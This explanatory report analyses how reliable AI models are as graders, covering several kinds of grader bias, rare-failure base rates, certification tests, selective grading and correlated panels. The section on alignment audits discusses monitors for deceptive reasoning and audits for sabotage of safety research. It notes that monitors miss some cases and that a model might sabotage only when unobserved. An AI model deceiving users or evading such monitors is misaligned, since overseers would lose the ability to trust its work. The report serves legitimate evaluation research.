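Suppose the grader answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and passes any answer that matches its own. System A is right on those 80 questions and five others, and system B on those 80 and 15 others. On the 20 questions that the grader gets wrong, a system can match it only by making the same mistake. A does so 15 times and B five times:

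| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 85% | 95% |
| Matches where the grader is right | 80 | 80 |
| Matches where the grader is wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Raw score | 95% | 85% |

The grader's verdicts are correct 80% of the time on both systems, but it passes every wrong answer, so its specificity is zero and J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is negative. Each extra question that a system gets right therefore lowers its raw score by a point, and grading more answers cannot fix this.

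The proof requires the systems to be at least as good as the grader on every question, which is rarely exactly true. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research that found that a more accurate classifier tends to be right on nearly all the examples a less accurate one gets right.

The researchers illustrate the reversal on the multiple-choice test MMLU, with GPT-4 as the grader. GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly. They took Claude Sonnet's answers and created two fictitious systems by correcting enough mistakes to raise accuracy by five points in one and ten in the other. Grading all three systems against GPT-4's answers reversed their order.

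In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, graded the ten models with the highest MMLU scores on the HELM leaderboard in July 2024. The ranking changed a great deal but did not reverse completely. Among real systems, a better one can still miss questions that a worse one gets right, and because MMLU has four options, a system and the grader can choose different wrong answers.

These models are old, but evaluators can recreate the problem whenever they use a cheaper or older model to grade the newest ones without an answer key. A correct key removes this source of error because the grader compares each answer with the key instead of with the answer it would have given. The error is also removed on tasks where the grader can check an answer it could not have produced.

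### Self-preference and length bias

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own answers higher than they deserve. Testing for it requires other judges to score the same answers, because a strong model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used eight models both to answer medical questions and to rank all eight answers. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Every model favoured itself, including those whose answers the panel ranked among the worst, though the size of the effect varied considerably. Answer quality, the order of the answers and explicit knowledge of who wrote them did not explain the effect. Because the study compared the models' rankings with each other and not with people's, it shows that the graders treat their own answers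 differently but not which ranking is right.

If one of the competing models is the only grader, a preference of 1.22 places for its own answers could easily decide a close comparison. If all eight models grade and the evaluator averages their rankings, each model's preference for its own answers improves its average by only about 0.15 places, and all of them get a similar boost. The evaluator can also exclude each model's grades for its own answers.

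Leaving out those marks does not remove a preference for related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every grader it tested, all of which handle images as well as text. Among models based on Qwen, nine of the 12 scores for how one model treated another's outputs were also positive. That suggests a family preference, but only weakly, since nine or more positive scores would occur about 7% of the time if each score were equally likely to be positive or negative.

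Self-preference also doesn't appear in every setting, as GPT-4o's strict marking of its own fire-safety answers showed.

Length bias affects even systems unrelated to the grader. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes it as a tendency to give longer outputs higher scores even when the extra text adds no substance. This bias may do little harm to a ranking if all the systems write equally long answers, but if their lengths differ, it can produce the reversal in the earlier example. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10% of short incorrect answers and 30% of long ones. If three quarters of A's incorrect answers are long and all of B's are short, the grader's specificity is 0.75 on A and 0.90 on B.

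*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four graders and found length bias in all but one, Skywork. It warns that choosing a grader by its overall accuracy or its correlation with human preferences can hide such differences.

### Estimating bias while comparing systems

The regression that Dubois and colleagues proposed for checking graders can estimate these biases in the same analysis that compares the systems. For scores from 1 to 10, it assumes that each mark reflects a position φ on a continuous scale:

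φ = β₀ + β₁[grader] + β₂[system] + β₃[grader, system]

The probability of a score of j or lower is 1 / (1 + exp(φ − c_j)), where the cut-off points c_j are also estimated from the data. Because the cut-off points can be unevenly spaced, going from 5 to 6 need not mean the same improvement as going from 9 to 10.

The term β₂ shows which system is better, which is the main question. β₁ measures how generous each grader is to all systems alike, and β₃ measures whether a grader treats a particular system differently. An evaluator who leaves out β₃ assumes that each grader's bias is the same for every system on this scale. Dubois and colleagues therefore fit the regression with and without β₃ and compare how well the two versions predict the data.

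In one simulated example, a person and two model-based graders mark answers from systems A and B. Each grader comes from the same family as one of the systems. The regression shows that A is better, that both graders are stricter than the person, and that each seems to favour the system from its own family. But the uncertainty ranges for the self-preference effect partly overlap, so confirming it would take more data, even though the comparison between the systems is already clear.

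If only one grader marks the answers, the regression can't separate A's quality from the grader's favouritism towards it. A second grader can reveal that the two graders treat the systems differently, but the evaluator needs human marks on answers from both systems to establish which grader is right.

For pairwise comparisons, the framework can include length:

log-odds that the first answer wins = β₀ + β₁[pair of systems] + β₂[grader] + β₃[grader] × difference in length

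Each grader, human or model, has its own β₃. If people also choose longer answers more often, some of the extra length may be useful, and the bias is the amount by which the model's β₃ exceeds theirs. The β₁ terms show which system would tend to win if the answers were equally long. That system may not be the better one, because the adjustment also removes any real advantage that comes from writing more.

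An evaluator who needs only the right order can instead correct each system's score using human labels of that system's answers. In the example where uneven error put A ahead of B, PPI++ would need about 700 labels per system for an 80% chance of detecting B's true lead, assuming unlimited graded answers and a separate sample of questions for each system. Using human labels alone would take about 1,470 per system. Pooling the labels from both systems would leave A ahead, because subtracting the grader's average bias of +0.5 points from both scores would give 63.5% for A and 61.5% for B.

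## Detecting rare failures and certifying that a system meets a limit

A grader that works well on common errors can produce mostly false alarms when the failure it looks for is rare. Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts of a system, and the system deceives its user in 100 of them. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest ones, which is 999. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%, and the raw rate of flagged transcripts, 1.09%, is about eleven times the true deception rate of 0.1%.

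If b is the base rate:

precision = sensitivity × b / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

For half its flags to be right, the grader could wrongly flag no more than 90 honest transcripts, which requires a specificity of about 99.91%. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because a grader that caught all 100 failures with a specificity of 99% would still have a precision of only 9%.

The same grader looks very different at other base rates:

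| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Real failure rates vary at least this much. OpenAI measured undesirable behaviours in its models at rates spanning four orders of magnitude, so a grader with enough specificity to measure the most common behaviour could be useless for measuring the rarest.

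Overall agreement is high despite the problem because nearly all the transcripts are honest. At a base rate of 0.1%, agreement is 98.99% and balanced accuracy is 94.5%. Kappa is only 0.15 at that base rate, but on a labelled sample that is half failures, the same grader has a kappa of 0.89 and a precision of 99%.

### Finding failures, estimating their rate and certifying a limit

The harm from wrong flags depends on whether the evaluator wants examples for people to read, an estimate of how often the failure occurs, or assurance that its rate is below a limit.

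A grader used to find examples of failures mainly needs high sensitivity, because people can discard a wrong flag but will never see a failure the grader missed. Reading the 1,089 flagged transcripts turns up 90 failures, while reading 1,089 random ones would turn up about one. A flag is worth reading if the grader's precision exceeds the cost of reading the transcript divided by the benefit of finding a failure. If reading a transcript costs $10 and finding a deception is worth $1,000, precision must be above 1%.

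Specificity also matters here when reviewers have limited time. If they can read only 200 of the flags, they will find about 17 failures. A stricter grader with 60% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity would produce only 110 flags, and reviewers who read them all would find 60 failures.

Estimating the rate depends mainly on specificity. The Rogan–Gladen correction can remove the wrong flags from the raw rate only if the evaluator knows the grader's specificity almost exactly. In the example, an evaluator who believed it was 99.1% instead of 99% would get a corrected rate of 0.21%, twice the true rate, and one who believed it was 98.9% would get a negative rate. Believing that sensitivity was 80% instead of 90% would change the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

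Measuring specificity this precisely is impractical. To estimate within 0.05 percentage points how often the grader wrongly flags honest transcripts, people would have to label about 150,000 honest transcripts. They could estimate the failure rate directly, with the same margin, by labelling about 15,000 random transcripts.

It takes less work to have people check only the transcripts the grader flagged. They would confirm 90 failures, which puts the failure rate at 0.09% or more, but they wouldn't know how many failures the grader missed. Even if they read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found no failures, the 3/n rule would still allow about 99 among the unflagged transcripts, more than the grader had found.

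Checked flags also give a simple formula for the rate:

true rate = raw rate × precision / sensitivity

According to AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI used a model to look for deception in the reasoning its systems write before they answer. This monitor had a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84%, and OpenAI reported deceptive reasoning in 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's responses. If 2.1% is the share that the monitor flagged, the true rate is 2.1 × 0.81 / 0.84, or about 2.0%, because the wrong flags and the missed cases nearly cancel. These figures also imply that the monitor wrongly flags about 0.4% of honest responses. If a later model's reasoning were deceptive in only 0.1% of responses and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 0.49% of responses, and only 17% of those flags would be correct.

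To certify that a system's failure rate is below a limit, the evaluator must bound both the grader's false positive rate and its false negative rate. A grader with 99% specificity flags 1% of a faultless system's outputs, so the system would fail a 0.5% limit if the evaluator used the uncorrected rate. If the grader's sensitivity is low, it misses many failures, and an unsafe system could pass. The consequences are usually unequal, since rejecting a safe system delays a release while approving an unsafe one exposes users to harm.

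### False alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how graders at MagicSchool, whose AI products for schools have millions of teachers as users, raised too many wrong flags for staff to read. Each grader checks the products' replies afterwards for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a crisis or giving a pupil unearned praise, while a separate system moderates conversations as they happen. Over six months, the graders reported about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks. A second model re-examined those failures and did not corroborate 94% of them.

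The team changed 21 graders. For 16 of them, it replaced the single verdict with a panel of three to five runs of the same model. The panel flags a reply only if every run fails it, so it stops as soon as one run passes the reply, and most replies need only one run. The team also chose a model for each grader, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most judgments of tone and teaching, GPT-5.4 for mathematics and structure, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for one cheaper grader.

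The third change softened the rubrics so that most graders flagged only failures that were unambiguous, pervasive or evident from the reply as a whole. For example, the old rubric for excessive praise could fail a reply for three praising phrases in a short span, even if the reply also contained specific corrections. The new rubric uses the number of praising phrases only as supporting evidence.

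Requiring unanimity reduces only the false flags that vary from run to run. If a grader flags an acceptable reply on half of its runs, independently each time, five runs will all flag it only 3% of the time. If it makes the same mistake on every run, repeating the run doesn't help. Unanimity also lowers sensitivity, because five independent runs that each catch a failure 90% of the time will all catch it only 59% of the time.

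To measure the changes, the team used 2,482 invented test cases, and also 570 severe failures that it had planted to check that the graders still worked:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Graders that caught all their planted failures | 13 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

A unanimity rule on its own can only remove flags, so it does not explain the increase in confirmed failures. The new models may have caught more, and the team had tightened the wording of nine rubrics to target priority failures. The old audit may also have missed some real failures, because fixed rules dismissed many of its flags, whereas people checked all 88 new ones. Such misses could not explain the rise in precision, since even 100 of them would have put the old precision at only 3%.

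The new figures probably make the graders look somewhat better than they are, because the team used the same 2,482 cases to choose between versions. The study also doesn't separate the effects of the three changes. Repetition may have contributed less than the rubrics, because most of MagicSchool's panels used a Claude model. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) found in tests of the auditing tool Bloom that Claude graders rarely changed their score when they marked the same transcript again.

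### What planted failures cannot show

Planted failures make it possible to measure sensitivity even when a random sample of replies contains no severe failures, as may happen. With the softened rubrics, the graders still caught blatant failures in the 570 cases. But the team designed every case to be unambiguous and dropped the borderline ones, so a rubric that ignored everything except blatant failures would get a perfect result, and we can't tell from these cases how many moderate failures the graders now miss.

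Each grader was also tested on only a small number of planted failures. If a grader catches 12 out of 12, the 95% interval for its sensitivity extends down to 73.5%, and for 79 out of 79 it extends down to 95.4%. The four graders of critical failures, such as threats to student safety, had to catch every planted case before being deployed, so their results partly reflect selection.

Real failures may also look different from planted ones. Models wrote some of the planted cases, and some of those models also served as graders. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes, such as changes to an output's style, could raise a safety grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. A grader that catches every planted failure could therefore miss many real ones that are equally serious but worded differently.

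MagicSchool's system records the replies on which the runs disagreed. Failures that the panels missed are probably more common among these than among other unflagged replies, so reading a sample of them would be an efficient way to look for lost sensitivity. Rohlfs and colleagues accept some missed failures because the graders only direct analysts' attention. They consider the unanimity rule unsuitable for moderating live conversations, where a missed failure would reach a pupil.

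### A certification test for a noisy grader

An evaluator can certify a system with a statistical test that assumes the true failure rate is at or above the limit. The system passes only if its results would be very unlikely under that assumption. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng and colleagues design such a test for an imperfect grader that uses a small labelled sample and a much larger set of outputs that only the grader has marked.

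Suppose the limit is 10%. People label 400 random outputs and find 20 failures. The grader flags 18 of those failures and 19 of the other 380 outputs, and it also marks 10,000 new outputs. The test then has four steps:

1. **Estimate the grader's error rates.** Its sensitivity (s) is 18/20, or 0.90. The share of good outputs that it wrongly flags (f) is 19/380, or 0.05.
2. **Translate the limit into a raw rate.** If a system were exactly at the limit, the grader would flag r = f + (s − f) × 0.10 = 13.5% of its outputs.
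3. **Subtract a margin for uncertainty.** The margin comes from the formula below and is 2.1 percentage points here.
4. **Compare the raw rate with the result.** The evaluator certifies the system only if the grader flags less than 11.4% of the 10,000 outputs.

For a 5% risk of false certification, the margin is:

margin = 1.645 × √[r(1 − r)/n + L² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/m₀]

Here L is the limit, n is the number of outputs that only the grader marked, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled failures and labelled good outputs. The last two terms allow for uncertainty about the grader. Without them, the margin would be only 0.6 points. A system with a raw rate of 12% fails the test even though its corrected failure rate is 8.2%, because the labelled sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 10%.

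The test caps the chance of certifying a system whose true failure rate is at or above the limit, but not the chance of rejecting a safe system. The guarantee is also approximate, because Feng and colleagues prove a cap of 5% plus an error that shrinks as the three sample sizes grow. It covers only a single test. A developer who submitted 20 unsafe versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, would have a 64% chance of getting at least one certified.

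The test's power, meaning its chance of certifying a system that is really below the limit, rises with the grader's sensitivity and specificity and with the system's distance from the limit. Even so, ignoring the grader can be better. If θ is the true failure rate and the samples are large, the test has more power than the human labels alone only if:

(s − f)² > [L² × s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)]

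In the example, with a true failure rate of 5%, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 1.23, so the grader does not help. The 400 labels alone would certify the system about 99% of the time, while the test with the grader would certify it about 96% of the time. The grader would be worth using only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 2% of good outputs.

This requirement becomes very strict for rare failures. If the limit is 0.1%, the true failure rate is 0.05% and the grader's sensitivity is 90%, its specificity must be about 99.98%. The grader in the opening example wrongly flags about 45 times as many good outputs as this specificity allows.

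Feng and colleagues tried the test on simulated data, on small models that classified comments as toxic or hateful, and on the safety of answers from the model Alpaca-7B. False certifications stayed at about 5%, as intended. With accurate graders, the test certified safe systems considerably more often than a test that used labels alone, but with poor graders it could certify them less often. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually had more power, and an ideal version that used the grader's exact error rates had even more. One of the simulations used a limit of 25%, so its result is weak evidence about failures that occur once in a thousand outputs.

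Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare or the labelled sample is very small. If the limit is 0.1%, for example, people might find two failures among 1,000 labelled transcripts, and the grader might flag those two and nothing else. Both s(1 − s) and f(1 − f) are then zero, so the formula makes no allowance for grader error. The test will certify the system if the grader flags fewer than 84 of 100,000 new transcripts.

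But a grader that catches only half of failures has a one-in-four chance of catching both of those two. If the system's true failure rate were 0.15%, such a grader would flag about 75 of the new transcripts, and the system would probably pass. The test would also have made no use of the failure rate in the labels, which was two in 1,000, or twice the limit. Feng and colleagues suggest that Clopper–Pearson confidence limits could make the test more robust, because they allow for the possibility that a grader misses some failures even if it caught two out of two.

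For a rare failure, it is often better to have people read every transcript the grader flags. Suppose they confirm 30 failures among 100,000 transcripts. With 95% confidence, the rate of failures that the grader can catch is below about 41 per 100,000. The true rate is then below 0.1% as long as the grader catches more than 41% of real failures. Wrong flags only add reading time, but the certification depends on this assumption about the grader's sensitivity. Planted failures can support the assumption if they are no easier to detect than real ones.

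### How automated alignment audits check their graders

Alignment audits look for behaviour such as deception or sabotage, which developers hope is rare. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model simulates the users and software that a system interacts with, and another model grades the transcripts. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

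Petri's grader scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flags the most concerning ones for people to read. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the evaluation "very provisional" and recommends reading transcripts as well as tracking the scores. Neither the announcement nor Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports how often the grader agrees with people. *Petri 2.0* used three different models as graders and describes the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing systems, because their absolute size depends on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour. Petri's *Scorer* documentation advises users who add their own traits to check a sample of the scores by hand. This evidence supports using Petri to find examples, since a person who reads a flagged transcript can see whether the flag was right.

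The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an audit built on Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as assistants inside an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). A grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage. People reviewed a subset of the flagged transcripts, and every flag they checked was wrong.

UK AISI got the same result in a later audit. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, lists the models as Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If none of these models ever sabotaged its work, the grader's precision would be zero however high its specificity, so the false alarms do not show that the grader was poor. But an evaluator who published the raw rates would have reported sabotage that people could not find.

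Reviewers cannot tell how much sabotage the grader missed by checking only what it flagged. Souly and colleagues note that the grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed cases of sabotage. They also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught. Their results are therefore initial evidence against sabotage in these scenarios, but they do not set an upper limit on its rate.

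Bloom, also from Anthropic, is meant to measure how often a known behaviour occurs. Its grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared 11 graders with those labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores, where it must be accurate for a cut-off at 7 to work.

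In a second check, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten quirks, one at a time, and compared each instructed model with the same model without the instruction. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often.

These checks support using Bloom to compare systems on behaviour that its scenarios provoke often, but not to estimate the rate of a rare failure. Even if all 40 labelled transcripts had been free of the behaviour and the grader had flagged none of them, it could still wrongly flag up to 7% of such transcripts. Bloom's scenarios are also designed to provoke the behaviour, so wrong flags are a smaller share of all flags, but the measured rate does not apply to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimate the rate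 in ordinary use by taking conversations from an earlier model's deployment and having the new model write the next response.

Anthropic has also tested a whole audit with planted cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Of these checks, this one is closest to what certification needs, because it measures whether the audit reaches the right verdict on a model. But none of the three saboteurs had been trained to conceal its sabotage, and an audit that missed half of such saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight.

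## Relying on the grader's verdict on a single answer

Mistakes that cancel out in an average still matter to anyone who acts on a single verdict. When the true score is 75%, the grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives exactly the right raw score, because it wrongly fails 7.5% of all answers and wrongly passes another 7.5%. It fails 25% of answers in total, so 30% of the answers it fails are correct (7.5 / 25). A school could use this grader to report the average for a large year group, but if it passed or failed each student on one answer, three in ten of the students who failed would deserve a pass.

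Correcting the score doesn't help these students, because neither the Rogan–Gladen correction nor PPI++ can identify which verdicts are wrong. The reliability of a single verdict depends on the precision for that kind of verdict, here 90% for passes and 70% for failures. These figures are averages, and the risk of a wrong verdict may be much higher on a hard question. A person who checks each verdict, as with flags for rare failures, can catch the wrong ones, but often nobody checks.

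### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, developers generate several answers to a prompt, have a grader score them and keep the one with the highest score. The choice depends on the grader's scores for just those few answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this method on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the dataset.

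The correlation across all the answers was 0.47, which might seem good enough. Landesberg then measured how much the selection gained:

recovery = (quality of the grader's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random choices)

Recovery was only 21%. GPT-5 chose the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, and a random choice would have found it for 25%.

Most of the overall correlation of 0.47 came from differences between prompts. Some prompts had good answers from every model and others had poor ones, and both sets of scores reflected this. These differences made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, but they don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. These figures imply that differences between answers to the same prompt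 contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

Ties also made it harder to choose between answers. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons. In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the grader gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74, even if that score accurately reflects the average quality of answers to the prompt.

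Landesberg found the same pattern in five other graders on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Grader | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Rescaling these graders' scores to fit the reference scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because rescaling that keeps the scores in order doesn't change which answer ranks first. Easy cases can also hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main test, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the original four answers.

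Asking the grader to compare answers directly removed most of the ties. GPT-5's scores tied on 60% of 7,000 pairs of answers, and recovery was 21%. When Landesberg showed GPT-5 both answers and asked which was better, only 4% of pairs tied and recovery rose to 61%. On the pairs where its scores had tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 nearly always chose one answer, and 78.5% of those choices were right. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish many of these answers, but its scores were too coarse to reflect the differences.

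Results were mixed when the grader had to choose among four answers. When Landesberg combined the available pairwise comparisons for 3,741 prompts, recovery was 51%, against 21% from scores, but hardly any of these prompts had comparisons of all six possible pairs. Scores worked better in two smaller tests where the grader did compare every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26% from scores and 12% from comparisons. In a pilot with GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 80% from scores and 69% from comparisons. Both samples are small, and the pilot must differ from the main test in some way, since recovery from GPT-5's scores was only 21% in the main test. A developer who needs to choose among four answers should therefore test the grader on that task rather than on pairs.

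### Accepting only confident verdicts

In selective grading, the evaluator accepts a verdict only if the grader's confidence is above a threshold, and sends the rest to a stronger grader or a person. Coverage is the share of cases accepted. As with flags for rare failures, the right threshold depends on costs. If a review costs $10 and is always right, and a wrong verdict costs $200, a verdict is worth accepting only if the chance that it is wrong is below 5%. The evaluator therefore needs a measure of confidence that reflects how often the grader is wrong.

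In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed such a method for choosing the better of two answers. Graders tend to be overconfident. On one dataset, the probability GPT-4-turbo gave its preferred answer differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by 22 points on average. Jung and colleagues instead have the grader judge each pair five times, each time with a different set of five examples of human preferences in its prompt, to imitate five different people. They use the average probability given to the preferred answer as the confidence, which reduced the gap to about 10 points.

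The evaluator then sets the threshold using a labelled sample of about 500 pairs:

1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Count how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human majority, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement.
3. Lower the threshold step by step, and keep the last one before the upper limit exceeds the target.

Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, and the evaluator compares it with the 90% upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate. At one threshold, the grader accepts 200 of the labelled pairs and disagrees with people on 12 of them (6%). The upper limit is about 8.8%, so this threshold passes. At the next, looser threshold, the grader accepts 260 pairs and disagrees on 21 (8.1%). The upper limit is about 10.7%, so the evaluator keeps the stricter threshold.

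The guarantee is that, for at least 90% of the labelled samples an evaluator might draw, at least 90% of the accepted verdicts will agree with people. Jung and colleagues tested this by passing each case from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4-turbo until one was confident enough. They accepted verdicts on 55.7% of cases for summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement, and on 63.2% for chatbot answers, with a target of 85%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met its target about 91% of the time on both datasets. Setting GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the observed disagreement alone, without an upper confidence limit, met the target only about half the time. Current graders would probably accept more cases at the same targets.

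The guarantee covers the accepted verdicts on average, not each one. In the example above, lowering the threshold added 60 verdicts, of which nine (15%) were wrong, although the error rate over all 260 accepted verdicts was 8.1%. The risk can also vary by subject. Suppose the grader accepts 800 verdicts on general questions, of which 5% are wrong, and 200 on legal questions, of which 30% are wrong. Overall agreement is 90%, which meets the target, but anyone relying on a legal verdict faces a 30% risk of error.

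The accepted cases also tend to be easier than the rest. Jung and colleagues collected several human votes on each chatbot comparison and found that, on average, 90% of people agreed with the majority on accepted cases, compared with 82% on rejected ones. A system's score on the accepted cases alone may therefore be a poor estimate of its score on the whole test.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, argue that methods like this reject too many cases. They show the grader both orders of each pair and average the probabilities, so that a verdict that depends on the order gets low confidence. They then choose the loosest threshold at which:

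errors + 1 ≤ target error rate × accepted verdicts

With 260 accepted verdicts and a target of 10%, this allows 25 errors, so the threshold with 21 errors would pass. But the guarantee is weaker, because the error rate stays within the target only on average over the possible labelled samples, and an evaluator with an unlucky sample may exceed the target. In tests with a 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual runs probably exceeded 10%.

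The same group's *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) increases coverage by grading uncertain cases a second time before the grader abstains. These guarantees would not cover Landesberg's choice among four answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that earlier guarantees applied only to pairs and extends them to larger sets of candidates.

### When confidence is misleading

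In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested selective grading with JEV, a cheap model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. They accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 0.9 and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's. On 1,610 pairs of answers, this combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost. They used GPT-6 Astra's verdict for 25% of the pairs from RewardBench but 65% of those from JudgeBench, where choosing the right answer often means working through a problem in mathematics, logic or code.

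A threshold that suits one kind of question can fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger grader, Li and colleagues used their procedure to choose a threshold of 0.7 using 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench. Accuracy on new JudgeBench pairs was 4.8 points lower than with GPT-5.6 Sol alone. In a later test on two new sets of questions, they chose a separate threshold for each set using 100 labelled pairs and required a margin for chance. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it referred 74% of the pairs to the stronger grader.

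A confidence threshold doesn't help if the grader is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Without a reference text, JEV agreed with human labels on only 53.5% of 200 chatbot responses that people had checked for false statements, yet its average confidence was 0.91. GPT-5.4 agreed on 56%, with an average confidence of 0.96. Writing style can cause a milder version of this problem. Among JEV's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was the more elaborately written one, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was.

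Evaluators can also estimate confidence by running the same grader several times. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, ran Qwen 2.5-72B ten times on students' short science answers and referred an answer to a person when too few of the runs agreed. As they required more agreement, accuracy on the accepted answers rose, but coverage fell:

| Marking scheme | Accuracy | Coverage |
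|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 77.4% to 81.1% | 98.2% to 85.6% |
| Five categories | 59.3% to 64.1% | 92.8% to 54% |

For correct-or-incorrect marking, these figures imply that the grader was right on only about 52% of the answers that the stricter rule removed, so disagreement between runs identified doubtful verdicts. With five categories, the grader was right on about 53% of the removed answers and 64% of those the rule kept, so disagreement was much less useful for separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Even under the strictest rule, 19% of the accepted correct-or-incorrect verdicts were wrong, because a grader can make the same mistake on every run.

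Some mistakes matter more than others, so the cases where the grader is most likely to be wrong are not always the most useful to refer. In Landesberg's study, the gap between the two highest scores barely predicted how much a check against the reference scores would improve the choice (correlation 0.01). When GPT-5 also gave a range for each score, the width of the range predicted the improvement better (correlation 0.26). Checking the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges brought 26% of the possible benefit, compared with 5% when Landesberg used the gap to choose which prompts to check.

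### Panels of graders and shared errors

A panel can be more accurate than its members if the graders make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If all three make the same mistakes, the majority verdict is right only 80% of the time, and a unanimous vote is no more reliable than one grader's verdict.

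Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent graders really are. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three sets of language-reasoning questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli converted the correlation between the graders' errors into a number of independent votes:

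effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

If the errors of any two graders have an average correlation of φ, then k graders are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. On the first set φ was 0.391, so nine graders were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At this correlation, adding more graders could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the first set, while a panel of nine independent graders with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. The best single grader did almost as well as the panel on that set and better on the other two. But an evaluator without labels can't tell which grader is best, and on the first set the panel was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than its average member. Choosing models from different companies helped little, because their errors were almost as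 correlated as those of models from the same company.

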